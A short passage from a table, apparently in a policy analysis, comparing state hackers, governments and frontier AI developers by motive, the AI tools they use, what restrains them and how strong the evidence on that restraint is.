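| State hackers | Information, and money in North Korea's case | Scaffolds around rented or free models, with government resources | Mostly better defences | Moderate, since exposure has not stopped similar campaigns |
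| Governments | Military advantage and fear of rivals | Agents on frontier models that they buy or control | Fear that their own weapons will fail, and possibly retaliation or sabotage | Mostly theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons |
| Frontier developers | Revenue and a lead over competitors | Frontier models and agents that run on them | Courts, regulators and damage to their reputation | Weak, since California's suit is undecided |
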